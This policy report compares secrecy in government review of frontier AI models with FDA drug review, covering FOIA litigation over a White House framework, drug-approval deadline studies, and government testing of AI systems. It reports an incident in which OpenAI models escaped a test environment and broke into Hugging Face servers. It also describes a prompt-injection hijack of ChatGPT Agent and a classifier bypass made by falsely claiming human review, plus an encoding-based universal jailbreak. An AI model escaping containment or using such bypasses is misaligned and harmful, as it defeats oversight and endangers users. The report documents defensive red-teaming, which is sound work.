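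Congress had meanwhile added a different harm requirement. Since 2016, an agency withholding records has had to show that it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a journalist sought unpublished records about eteplirsen, a drug for muscular dystrophy. The appeals court in New York let the FDA withhold them because it found that release would foreseeably harm the manufacturer's commercial interests. Neither the old test nor the new one includes the benefit of release to patients, and the appeals court in Washington refused in 1999 to weigh that benefit under Exemption 4.

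Three other exemptions matter for AI review, and they mostly protect the government's interests rather than a company's. Exemption 1 covers records that officials have properly classified for national security. Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires secrecy. Exemption 5 covers internal government papers that an agency could keep from its opponent in a lawsuit, such as legal advice, some presidential communications, and deliberations before a decision.

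### European and Californian rules

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. The duty covers trade secrets, source code, inspections, audits and national security, with exceptions for journalism and for whistleblowers who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. Officials may ask only for data strictly necessary for their task and must delete it when they no longer need it. Deletion protects the developer against later leaks, but it also prevents anyone from checking years afterwards what the officials saw.

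A European can still request a model report under the EU's general rules on access to documents. Those rules require an institution to consider whether an overriding public interest favours disclosure before it withholds a document to protect a company's commercial interests. An applicant could therefore argue that people ought to know about a dangerous finding even if publication would hurt the developer, an argument that Exemption 4 excludes. It is unclear whether the argument would succeed for a report on an AI model.

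California's SB 53 exempts employee whistleblower reports, incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks from public-records requests. Legislators justified the exemption by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. That is true of some incident reports, but the exemption also covers harmless ones because it depends on the type of document, not its contents.

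### How far the arguments for secrecy reach

Companies have long argued that rivals would copy what they paid for. Trials of a new drug can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a competitor with the full results might use them to win approval in a country that accepts another company's data. Critics usually reply that a government can protect this investment without keeping the evidence secret. Since 1984, American law has generally barred generic manufacturers from relying on a wholly new drug's trials for about five years, even if the trials are public.

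AI developers have no equivalent protection, but a published test result would give their rivals less. A company can't use Anthropic's safety scores to get its own model approved, because nobody approves models. It could use the weights, architecture or training recipe to copy the model. The risk of copying is therefore a strong reason to keep those details secret, but a weak reason to withhold a verdict on the model and no reason to withhold a review rule that the government wrote.

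Officials have their own reason to promise secrecy. Without it, a developer worried about press coverage of failed tests might hand over less information, or keep the model away from testers altogether. This is a serious worry when review is voluntary. It applies to the verdict too, since a public failing grade would hurt the company at least as much as a leaked document. American bank supervisors keep each bank's safety rating secret for similar reasons. But the FDA doesn't have to rely on goodwill, because a company that conceals a known danger in a drug application risks prosecution. Officials reviewing AI models need to offer secrecy in return for candour largely because the government has chosen not to make disclosure compulsory.

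The need for candour is a poor argument for keeping the rules secret. After the White House showed its August framework to a handful of companies, Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry concern that other firms might not take part because they knew too little about it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares AI with banking, where outside auditors need to understand how regulators define a violation. The comparison supports publishing the rules more strongly than publishing the results, because bank supervisors publish their rating criteria but keep the ratings confidential.

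AI testers also worry that developers will train on the tests, which could inflate a model's score or teach it to look harmless. This is a good reason to hide the questions and scoring details while a test is in use, but a weak one for hiding the result, because knowing that a model failed a biology test gives developers nothing to train it on. Hiding tests also prevents outsiders from catching mistakes like the leaked variable name in OpenAI's protein test.

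The danger of helping attackers justifies more secrecy than any of these arguments does, at least for a while. A working exploit is dangerous until the software's owner fixes the flaw, and instructions for making a pathogen may be dangerous indefinitely. A verdict is much less useful to an attacker. A thief might learn from it which model is worth stealing, but developers often advertise their models' hacking skills anyway.

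OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack suggests how much a company can publish after a serious incident. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped an internal testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident, which included an explanation of why its safeguards had failed. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day, using about 1,300 transcripts. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from a nonprofit's lawsuit over the secret framework, contrasts this speed with the government's silence about its own testing. The contrast is fair, though OpenAI had invited the two groups and controlled what they could see.

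The best argument for a secret rule is that companies would game a public one. A developer that knows the exact threshold for a "covered frontier model" could configure its model to score just below it. Drug companies know what they have to prove too, but the FDA wants them to aim at the standard because a drug that meets it probably works. Aiming at a threshold is harmful only if a company can pass the test without making the model safer. Companies may well be able to do that with current AI tests, so there is a reasonable case for hiding the numerical threshold. The case for hiding who conducts the review, how long it lasts, or how a company appeals is much weaker.

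FOIA gives little direct support to the gaming argument. For decades agencies used Exemption 2, which covers internal personnel rules, to withhold guidance that people could use to evade the law. The Supreme Court ended this in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). A separate exemption still covers law-enforcement techniques, but an agency outside law enforcement needs another ground to withhold its rules, most obviously classification.

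Secret rules also favour the companies that know them. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* complains that a few large firms can act on the standards while everyone else has to guess what they are.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

A week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's account, attributes it to unnamed sources and identifies National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep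 testing and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so the pause may have been as much about who was in charge as about what the reports contained.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a 30 June letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) reproduces the letter. Budd accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical and asked only that CAISI publish "to the extent possible". His case for publication was mostly about competition with China. He argued that published findings help American researchers and test-makers, and that CAISI's public work on security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek had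 helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

The DeepSeek example is awkward for the administration. Anyone can download those models, so CAISI didn't need the company's trust to test them. Publishing the results therefore exposes no secret submission and can't make DeepSeek less candid. The risk of helping attackers might justify leaving out some technical details, but a halt that also covered such reports would have gone well beyond what the usual arguments for confidentiality support.

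### The lawsuit over the framework

On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the review framework was complete and indicated that it was unclassified, but said this was no reason to broadcast it to everyone. People briefed on the White House meetings nevertheless described some of its contents to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), including the exemption for open models and the definition of a covered model. A covered model must have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but "state-of-the-art" isn't clearly defined.

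Protect Democracy requested the document under FOIA on 7 August from the Office of the National Cyber Director, OSTP, the Treasury, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that had issued the June directive against Anthropic's models. The requests covered the framework's text, participants, terms and legal authority, as well as GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had set up under the same order. They left out the classified benchmarks and thresholds, so the dispute was about procedure, not about whether the public should see an exploit or a hacking score.

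When Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, it had received no records. Cairncross's office had replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, and the other agencies hadn't addressed the substance of the requests. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) asked the court to order the agencies to search for records by 15 September and to release them, or give reasons for withholding them, by 30 September. It argued that each new model was reviewed under rules that outsiders couldn't examine in time to matter. The complaint adds that Congress can't properly oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that companies left out of the programme can't find out why.

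OSTP responded with 132 pages by mid-September. The speed astonished Marcus (2026), who reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that OSTP had blanked out nearly everything. Readers could learn little except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the conversation.

On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four items: the framework's text, records that disclosed GOLD EAGLE's terms to AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records identifying the legal authority for both programmes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later refused to produce key documents despite an agreement that month.

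Cairncross's office sent the refusal letter on 30 October on behalf of all four agencies. The letter came with a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and names the exemption the agency relies on. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the index covers 30 records totalling 60 pages, and that the government withheld every page on the ground that it could not reasonably separate any part for release.

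| Records withheld | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners cleared for early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

In its October letter, the government warned that disclosing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security", which is hard to reconcile with what the White House official had said in August. Protect Democracy had already argued that the executive order provides for classified benchmarking but not for a classified framework. The official's remark doesn't decide the matter, because American classification rules allow officials to classify a record after someone has requested it, if a senior official takes personal responsibility. Courts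 also tend to defer to the government on such questions. In a 2025 case about intelligence records, the judge applied Exemptions 1 and 3 by asking whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods (Department of Justice, *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI*, 2025). A description of a 30-day review period would seem to reveal none of these, though a description of how the NSA tests a model might.

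The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for Exemption 3. The law encourages companies to tell the government about cyber threats, in part by keeping their reports out of FOIA. It fits a company's warning about a flaw in a power grid better than it fits a document that the government wrote and gave to the companies.

Exemption 5 protects deliberations, so a draft has a better claim to protection than a final policy. The White House called the framework complete on 3 August, but Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, wrote that the companies met the next day to review the "current draft". However, the exemption covers papers within or between agencies, and the government had shown this one to companies with a large commercial interest in it. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme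 Court refused the exemption for papers exchanged with Indian tribes that were seeking water from the government, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests.

Samuel Hammond, AI policy director at the Foundation for American Innovation, also requested the framework. He told The Daily Signal (*SCOOP*, 2026) that the agencies have no executive privilege and that final decisions like this are "textbook public records". He overstates the point about privilege, because agencies can withhold presidential communications under Exemption 5, and the October letter cites that ground. But in 2013 a federal judge in Washington rejected the same claim for a presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had circulated widely as policy. If the framework is final and companies have to follow it, that ruling supports Hammond's argument for release.

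The draft executive order is the easiest record for the government to defend withholding. It dates from nine days before the president signed the final version, and it includes discussion between Cairncross's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Anyone who wants officials to get frank legal advice should probably accept some secrecy here. It is more surprising that the government cites this draft as its record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The index lists no final legal opinion and no record described as GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation.

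The government claims commercial confidentiality only for the 28 messages to developers. It justifies the claim by saying that the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that developers gave to Cairncross's office. A customer list has a strong claim to protection under *Argus Leader*. The claim is weaker for the government's own choice of partners, because Exemption 4 applies to information obtained from someone else. In 2010 the appeals court in New York rejected a similar claim by the Federal Reserve, which wanted to withhold the names of banks that had received its emergency loans. The court reasoned that the Fed had made the loans itself and so hadn't obtained that information from the banks. A judge might likewise protect the names on a developer's list but release the names of the partners that officials approved.

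Those names matter to other companies. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* says membership of the trusted-partner programme is possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. The dates also show that officials were clearing companies for early access before the rules existed in their final form. The first message went out on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework.

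The hardest claim to defend may be that nothing in the 60 pages can be released separately. FOIA requires an agency to release whatever it can reasonably separate from exempt material, and some of the framework presumably repeats the published executive order. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), senators had asked the administration for an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. A framework written that way could keep its thresholds in the annex and make its procedure public.

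As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions. If the case reaches that stage, the government must justify each withholding, and the judge can read the records in private before deciding.

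## What drug reviewers do with company data, and what deadlines and staffing do to their decisions

FDA reviewers work mostly out of public view, on data that outsiders can rarely check at the time. Between 2000 and 2012, the agency turned down half of all wholly new drugs the first time companies submitted them, which is good evidence that its review matters. It also approved drugs whose dangers emerged only later. It may approve such drugs more often when a deadline is close, although FDA economists dispute the evidence.

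### From application to decision

A drug application can run to 100,000 pages (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*). FDA staff first take up to 60 days to check that the application is complete enough to review. They seldom refuse one at this stage, and those they do refuse tend to have serious gaps. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* reports that 44.7% of the refusals involved missing evidence that the drug works. In 26.2% of the refusal letters, the FDA noted that the company had ignored advice it received before applying.

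A team of physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists then divides the file. The company has to supply patient-level data: separate records of doses, test results and side effects for each person in a trial. The statisticians use these records to repeat the company's main analysis and to try others. Meanwhile, inspectors visit some of the clinics that ran the trials and compare patients' original records with what the company submitted.

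Other inspectors visit the factories that will make the drug, and their findings can hold up an application. *An Evaluation of US Food and Drug Administration's Program* covers 260 applications to supply HIV drugs to poorer countries. The FDA sent 95 of the applicants at least one complete response letter, which tells a company why the agency will not approve its application in its present form. Facility inspections accounted for a fifth of the reasons the FDA gave.

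The FDA generally consults an advisory committee of outside experts on contentious drugs. Company scientists and FDA reviewers both present the data at a public meeting, so outsiders can hear the reviewers' doubts before the agency decides. But the committee can only advise on what it is told. In 2002 inspectors found that a doctor who had enrolled more than 400 people in a trial of the antibiotic telithromycin (Ketek) had fabricated data. The trial had about 24,000 patients, and no summary of it would have revealed the fabrication. FDA managers did not mention the problem when the committee met in January 2003, and the committee voted 11 to 1 in favour of the drug. The FDA approved Ketek in 2004, then withdrew approval for two of its three uses in 2007 after reports of liver failure.

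At the end of the review, the FDA either approves the drug or sends the company a complete response letter. For decades it seldom published these letters. A company that receives one can run new trials, fix its factory or give up. The FDA can approve a drug while some questions about it remain unanswered. It approved 110 new drugs and biologics between 2009 and 2012, and required at least one follow-up study for 97 of them, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*.

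### What patient-level data adds

Suppose a company counts side effects only while patients are taking its drug. If a patient stops because of chest pain and has a heart attack a month later, the heart attack will not appear in the company's table. A statistician with the patient-level data can do an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts heart attacks among everyone assigned to the drug, whether or not they kept taking it. If the two counts differ a lot, the reviewers know that the result depends on the company's choice of when to stop counting.

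Reviewers can also check whether a drug seems to work overall because of excellent results at one hospital, or in a group of patients the company picked out after seeing the data. Between 2000 and 2012, the FDA refused 17 drugs partly because of inconsistencies like these. A company could summarize such a trial accurately and still give readers the wrong impression.

Regulators can review drugs without patient-level data. The European Medicines Agency has traditionally relied on companies' own analyses, and it began a pilot scheme for patient-level data only in 2022. But a reviewer who has only the company's analysis can question the choices behind it without being able to check how much they affect the results.

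For an AI model, the equivalent of patient-level data would be the full record of every prompt, answer and action in an evaluation, rather than the score. The EU's Code of Practice requires as few as five examples per evaluation, whereas the FDA would not accept the records of only five patients per trial from a drug company. The comparison is slightly unfair because government testers can also run the model themselves, but a test lasting a few weeks can't replace the developer's records of months of testing, including the tests that went badly.

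### Half of new drugs fail the first time

The best evidence that FDA review changes outcomes comes from inside the agency. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) draws on internal reviews and letters to companies, some of which outsiders could not have seen. It covers 302 drugs with active ingredients new to the US market, all first submitted between October 2000 and September 2012. The FDA approved 151 in the first round. It approved another 71 after resubmission, a median of 435 days after first refusing them. The other 80 still had no approval in June 2013.

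Many refusals resulted from badly designed trials. In 24 cases the reviewers could not tell what dose patients should take. In 20 the company had measured the wrong thing, such as a change in a laboratory reading that nobody had linked to patients feeling better or living longer. Another 20 drugs worked better than a placebo but seemed less effective than existing treatments. The most alarming group was 11 drugs whose trials had more deaths among patients on the new drug than on the comparison treatment. The differences were only numerical, so chance may explain some of them, but the FDA had approved none of the 11 by the end of the study.

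Safety problems were easier to fix than a lack of benefit. Of the 39 drugs that failed on safety alone, 61.5% eventually won approval, compared with 31.3% of the 48 that failed on efficacy alone. Sacks and colleagues explain that a company can sometimes deal with a risk through label warnings or limits on use, but can't do much about a drug that doesn't work.

This is close to what the hopeful hypothesis about AI review requires. The delays resulted from reviewers' findings, and companies that had just asked for permission to sell a drug are unlikely to have chosen to wait another year. The count also leaves out drugs that companies abandoned earlier because they expected the FDA to reject them.

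It is harder to show that the refusals were correct. The researchers were mostly FDA staff who sorted their own agency's decisions into categories by consensus. Patients never took most of the refused drugs outside trials, so nobody knows how many would have done more good than harm. 23 of the refusals were over manufacturing or labels, not safety or efficacy.

### What reviewers miss

Reviewers can find only the risks that a trial is large and long enough to reveal. The Hospitalist reported that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. A side effect that affects one patient in 5,000 will probably not occur in a trial of that size.

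Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, tracked the 222 new drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, with follow-up until February 2017. They found that 32% had at least one serious safety event after approval. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. The rest were 61 new boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, and 59 FDA safety announcements.

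A drug may need a new warning even if its reviewers made no mistake. Sometimes they could not have known about the risk, and sometimes the FDA knowingly accepts more uncertainty because patients have few alternatives. Under accelerated approval, for example, it can approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* counts 52 new cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, but only two left the market for safety reasons.

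### Rofecoxib

The FDA had information about a risk of Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, before the public did. It approved the drug on 20 May 1999. An agency reviewer noted at the time that the trials were too small to show whether the drug increased the risk of heart attacks and blood clots.

In June 2000 Merck sent the FDA the results of VIGOR, a much larger trial that had assigned about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis to either rofecoxib or naproxen, an older painkiller. The *New England Journal of Medicine* article on the trial, published that November, reported 17 heart attacks in the rofecoxib group and 4 in the naproxen group. Merck had told the FDA in October about three more heart attacks in the rofecoxib group. The article's authors later explained that these had happened after the cut-off date for the analysis. The public learned about them in February 2001,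 when the FDA released its reviewers' analysis for an advisory committee meeting.

So the FDA had the data a few months before the public, which saw them at a public meeting. The delays that followed were much longer, even though the data were now public. Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts, not that rofecoxib had harmed them, and the American label got a warning about heart risks only in April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial had also found more heart attacks and strokes. Many doctors evidently weren't careful with the drug even after the disclosure. Canadian regulators also issued a serious safety warning in April 2002, but rofecoxib was still the country's tenth most prescribed medicine in 2003, according to *How safe are new drugs?* (Lexchin, 2014).

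Results from Merck's trials of whether rofecoxib could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease stayed hidden for longer. In April 2001 Merck's staff made an intention-to-treat count of deaths in two of these trials and found 34 among 1,069 patients on rofecoxib and 12 among 1,078 on a placebo. The safety report that Merck sent the FDA in July counted only deaths during treatment or shortly after it. This gave 29 deaths on rofecoxib and 17 on the placebo, which reduced an almost threefold difference to less than twofold.

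FDA reviewers were concerned enough by the weaker figures to ask Merck about them that December. Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal published the intention-to-treat count in 2008, using documents disclosed in lawsuits. Confidential access let the FDA see a warning sign that the public couldn't. But Merck still controlled which analysis reached the agency first, even though it had a legal duty to report and could be prosecuted. AI developers that submit results voluntarily have more freedom to choose which analyses reviewers see.

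### User fees and the review clock

The FDA usually missed the 180-day limit in the 1962 law and faced no penalty for doing so. Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers (2024), in *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, found that the median review time for a new drug was 26.6 months before 1992. During these reviews, drug companies lost sales and patients with serious diseases waited for treatments that might help them.

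Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay the FDA fees, which it uses to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency aims to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline. The deadline was originally 12 months for standard drugs and 6 months for priority drugs, which treat serious conditions and promise a significant improvement. A 1997 law led to a 10-month deadline for standard drugs. Since 2012, the review period for wholly new drugs has started only after a 60-day check that the application is complete.

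The money made a large difference to staffing. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, according to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012). By 2008 fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA was spending on new drug reviews. The median review of drugs approved after a further law in 2012 took 9.9 months.

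Carpenter and colleagues point out that industry fees give a drug agency a reason to put meeting deadlines first. Congress has to renew the fees every few years, so an agency that misses its deadlines risks losing tens of millions of dollars and the staff they pay for. Everyone can see a missed deadline immediately, whereas the harm from a poor approval may take years to appear and is hard to trace to the review. This problem is narrower than the one critics often worry about, which is that an agency funded by industry will favour industry.

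### Approvals just before the deadline

The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA approves drugs. Carpenter and colleagues examined 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Once priority drugs had a six-month limit, a drug still under review in its sixth month was about eight times as likely to be approved that month as a drug in its fourth month. There was no such peak before the law. When the limit for standard drugs fell from 12 months to 10, the surge in approvals moved to the tenth month.

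The claim that the hurried approvals were worse is much more contentious. Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, first made it in March 2008 with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*. They took drugs the FDA had approved since the fee law and compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest. Of the drugs approved near a deadline, 14% had later received a boxed warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3% of the others.

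KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported the FDA's objection that the approval times in its own records were different. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, said that it "won't approve a drug if we're not ready". She was right on paper, because the deadline is for a decision and the FDA can meet it by refusing a drug. But a refusal disappoints the company and waiting patients, so reviewers who are short of time may find it harder to refuse a drug than to approve it.

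Carpenter corrected the data that summer. He admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings and said the FDA's records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others, a slightly narrower gap than before. That is roughly 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few more corrections either way could have changed the result noticeably.

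The 2012 study, the larger follow-up, covered 337 drugs and took account of the disease each drug treated, whether it had priority status and the company's experience. The odds of a new boxed warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved within two months of the deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. The second figure is less reliable than its size suggests because withdrawals are so rare.

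In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Clark Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had answered the first study, reanalysed these results. They reported clear errors in the data, corrected them and added factors they thought the original had wrongly left out. After these changes, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. The FDA has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Carpenter's team had already had to correct its data once.

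Downing and colleagues, who belonged to neither side, found a smaller effect in their own set of 222 drugs. Those approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). But drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others, when they should have had the highest rate if speed alone made approvals dangerous. A more likely explanation is that reviewers finish the straightforward applications early and take until close to the deadline on the difficult ones.

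The main reason to doubt that deadlines cause the safety problems is that drugs are not assigned to approval dates at random. A drug with puzzling trial results may both take longer to review and turn out to be riskier. Carpenter's team tried to account for this by comparing drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs that had spent a similar time under review before the fee law existed, and they still found more problems in the deadline group. This supports their case, but much else changed between those periods, including how closely the FDA monitored drugs after approval.

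CTV News listed several notorious drugs, including rofecoxib, as ones the FDA approved just before a deadline, but such cases are weak evidence that deadlines cause harm. A few more weeks of review would not have revealed the VIGOR results, which reached the FDA about thirteen months after it approved rofecoxib. The extra time might have produced a more careful label, though. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that looming deadlines cut short the late discussions about warnings and how to manage risks.

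Time limits probably affect AI review differently from drug review. The NSA's testers don't approve or refuse models, so they are under less pressure to reach a favourable verdict when their 30 days run out. But they also can't get more time by refusing an application, as FDA reviewers can.

### December and the ends of months

Cohen and colleagues looked for the effects of deadlines not set by law. They collected 3,312 American drug approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from regulators in Europe, Japan, China and South Korea up to 2014. December had 15% of the American approvals and 21% of the others, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly through the year. American approvals were also 45.5% more common in the last ten days of a month than in either of the other ten-day periods.

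Official targets don't explain this pattern. The FDA reports its output for a fiscal year that ends in September, and different regulators have different time limits. The researchers think that officials want to clear their desks before a break. In the United States approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving, but not in the other countries. They rose before the Lunar New Year in the three Asian countries and not in America or Europe. (The Asian result is a little odd for Japan, which moved its new year to 1 January in 1873.)

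Drugs approved in these surges later had more reports of side effects, including deaths and hospital stays. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects* reports about twice as many adverse effects for drugs approved at the end of the year. The researchers found no sign that the December drugs were unusually complex, and companies did not seem to time their applications to get a lenient December review. The problems were worse in years when regulators had approved few drugs before December and had more catching up to do.

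This is better evidence than a simple comparison of dates, but it has two weaknesses. Regulators do not consistently publish rejection dates, so we cannot tell whether they became more lenient in December or just made more decisions, both approvals and rejections. Side-effect reports are also an imperfect measure of safety, because doctors and patients report only some side effects, and a popular drug will collect more reports than an equally risky drug that few people take.

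Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it counts only the harm. They add that if regulators are normally too cautious, less careful reviews in December might even do some good by letting useful drugs through. The researchers would still prefer regulators to spread approvals more evenly, or to re-examine some rushed approvals before making them final.

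### The benefits of faster review

Patients can die from waiting for a drug as well as from its side effects, but deaths from waiting are much less likely to appear in a study of drug safety. The opinion article *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* makes this case with two older studies. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that the 1962 drug law had greatly slowed the arrival of new medicines without a measurable gain in safety. A year later the pharmacologist William Wardell described a "drug lag", in which Americans waited longer than people elsewhere for the same drugs. Both studied the system before the 1992 reform introduced user fees, so their work shows that slow review can harm patients but not that the reform worked.

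In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), Tomas Philipson and three co-authors tried to measure the effects of the reform. They estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs from the same period that companies withdrew for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. On their assumptions, the benefit was therefore at least three times the harm. But they calculated the benefit from what people paid for the drugs and then converted the money into years of life, which is reasonable only if sales are a good guide to how much a drug helps. Their estimate of harm also left out drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings.

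Even so, the estimate is a reason not to assume that every extra month of review improves safety. Much of the increase in speed presumably came from doubling the staff, which is different from asking the same people to work faster.

Reviewers can also save time by starting sooner. Under the FDA's Real-Time Oncology Review programme, companies send their main results for cancer drugs before the full application is ready. Dhodapkar, Ross and Ramachandran (2023), in *US Food and Drug Administration Review Time of Supplemental New Indication Approvals*, found a median review time of 3 months under the programme, compared with 6 months for other priority reviews. The study's programme group included only 12 approvals, all for new uses of drugs already on sale, and the FDA may have picked easier applications. The researchers caution that faster review needs enough staff.

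### Staff cuts since 2025

In April 2025 the FDA cut about 3,500 jobs, more than one in six. The health department had said the cuts would spare drug reviewers and inspectors. But reviewers rely on many other staff, and the cardiologist Becker (2026) writes in *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity* that senior decision-makers on drug safety and approval were among those who left. The Division of Drug Information, which answers questions from doctors and the public and handles reports of side effects, lost 75% to 90% of its staff. The FDA was already short of inspectors, whose vacancy rate rose from 9% in 2021 to 16% in 2024.

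Becker expects slower reviews and later discovery of side effects, but does not measure either. In June 2025 the drug company KalVista announced that the FDA would miss the deadline for deciding on its treatment for hereditary angioedema, a swelling disorder, because of a heavy workload and limited resources. The agency approved the drug a few weeks later. It had also missed deadlines before the cuts, so one late decision is weak evidence of their effect.

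Even if review times stayed the same after the cuts, reviews could have become less thorough, because understaffed reviewers can meet their deadlines by checking less. That would take longer to show up in the agency's statistics than missed deadlines would. The 36 cancer drugs that ran into safety problems after accelerated approval had been on sale for a median of 2.2 years before the FDA first acted. By December 2026, a drug approved just after the cuts had been on the market for about 20 months, which is shorter than that median.

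## Whether confidential AI testing has changed decisions about release

No government test is publicly known to have kept a frontier AI model off the market, whereas the FDA often refuses a new drug the first time a company submits it. Government testers have found serious flaws, though, and developers have fixed many of them, some before launch. American officials restricted two companies' models in June 2026, but as far as is publicly known, neither restriction began with a finding by the government's own testers.

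A review can have four outcomes for a release. It may have no effect, because the testers found nothing or the developer went ahead regardless. A repair after launch also counts as no effect, since it protects users but doesn't change the release. The developer may fix a flaw before release. The model may come out later, or to fewer people. Or it may not come out at all, which counts as a refusal whether a government or the company decides.

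### Flaws that government testers reported in 2025

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described what CAISI and AISI had found in their systems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) covers CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. CAISI had early access, which helped it learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. It found two flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because of other protections. The testers then combined them with a hijacking attack, which hides instructions in material the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into.

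CAISI found serious flaws that OpenAI had missed in a product people were already using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

AISI's work with OpenAI probably changed the products OpenAI released. From May 2025, AISI's testers attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which came out in July and August. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, AISI attacked them again, and the two teams met about once a week. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to retrain its classifiers. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system, and they set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user. OpenAI doesn't date the individual fixes, so some may have come after the launches.

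Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that both institutes tested the company's classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before those models came out. The testers got past the safeguards by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, a flaw Anthropic patched. They also found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on a wide range of harmful requests, which encoded the conversation in a way the classifiers failed to recognise. Anthropic says this jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards rather than patch a single flaw. It also says the testers found flaws both before and after release, but does not say which were found when.

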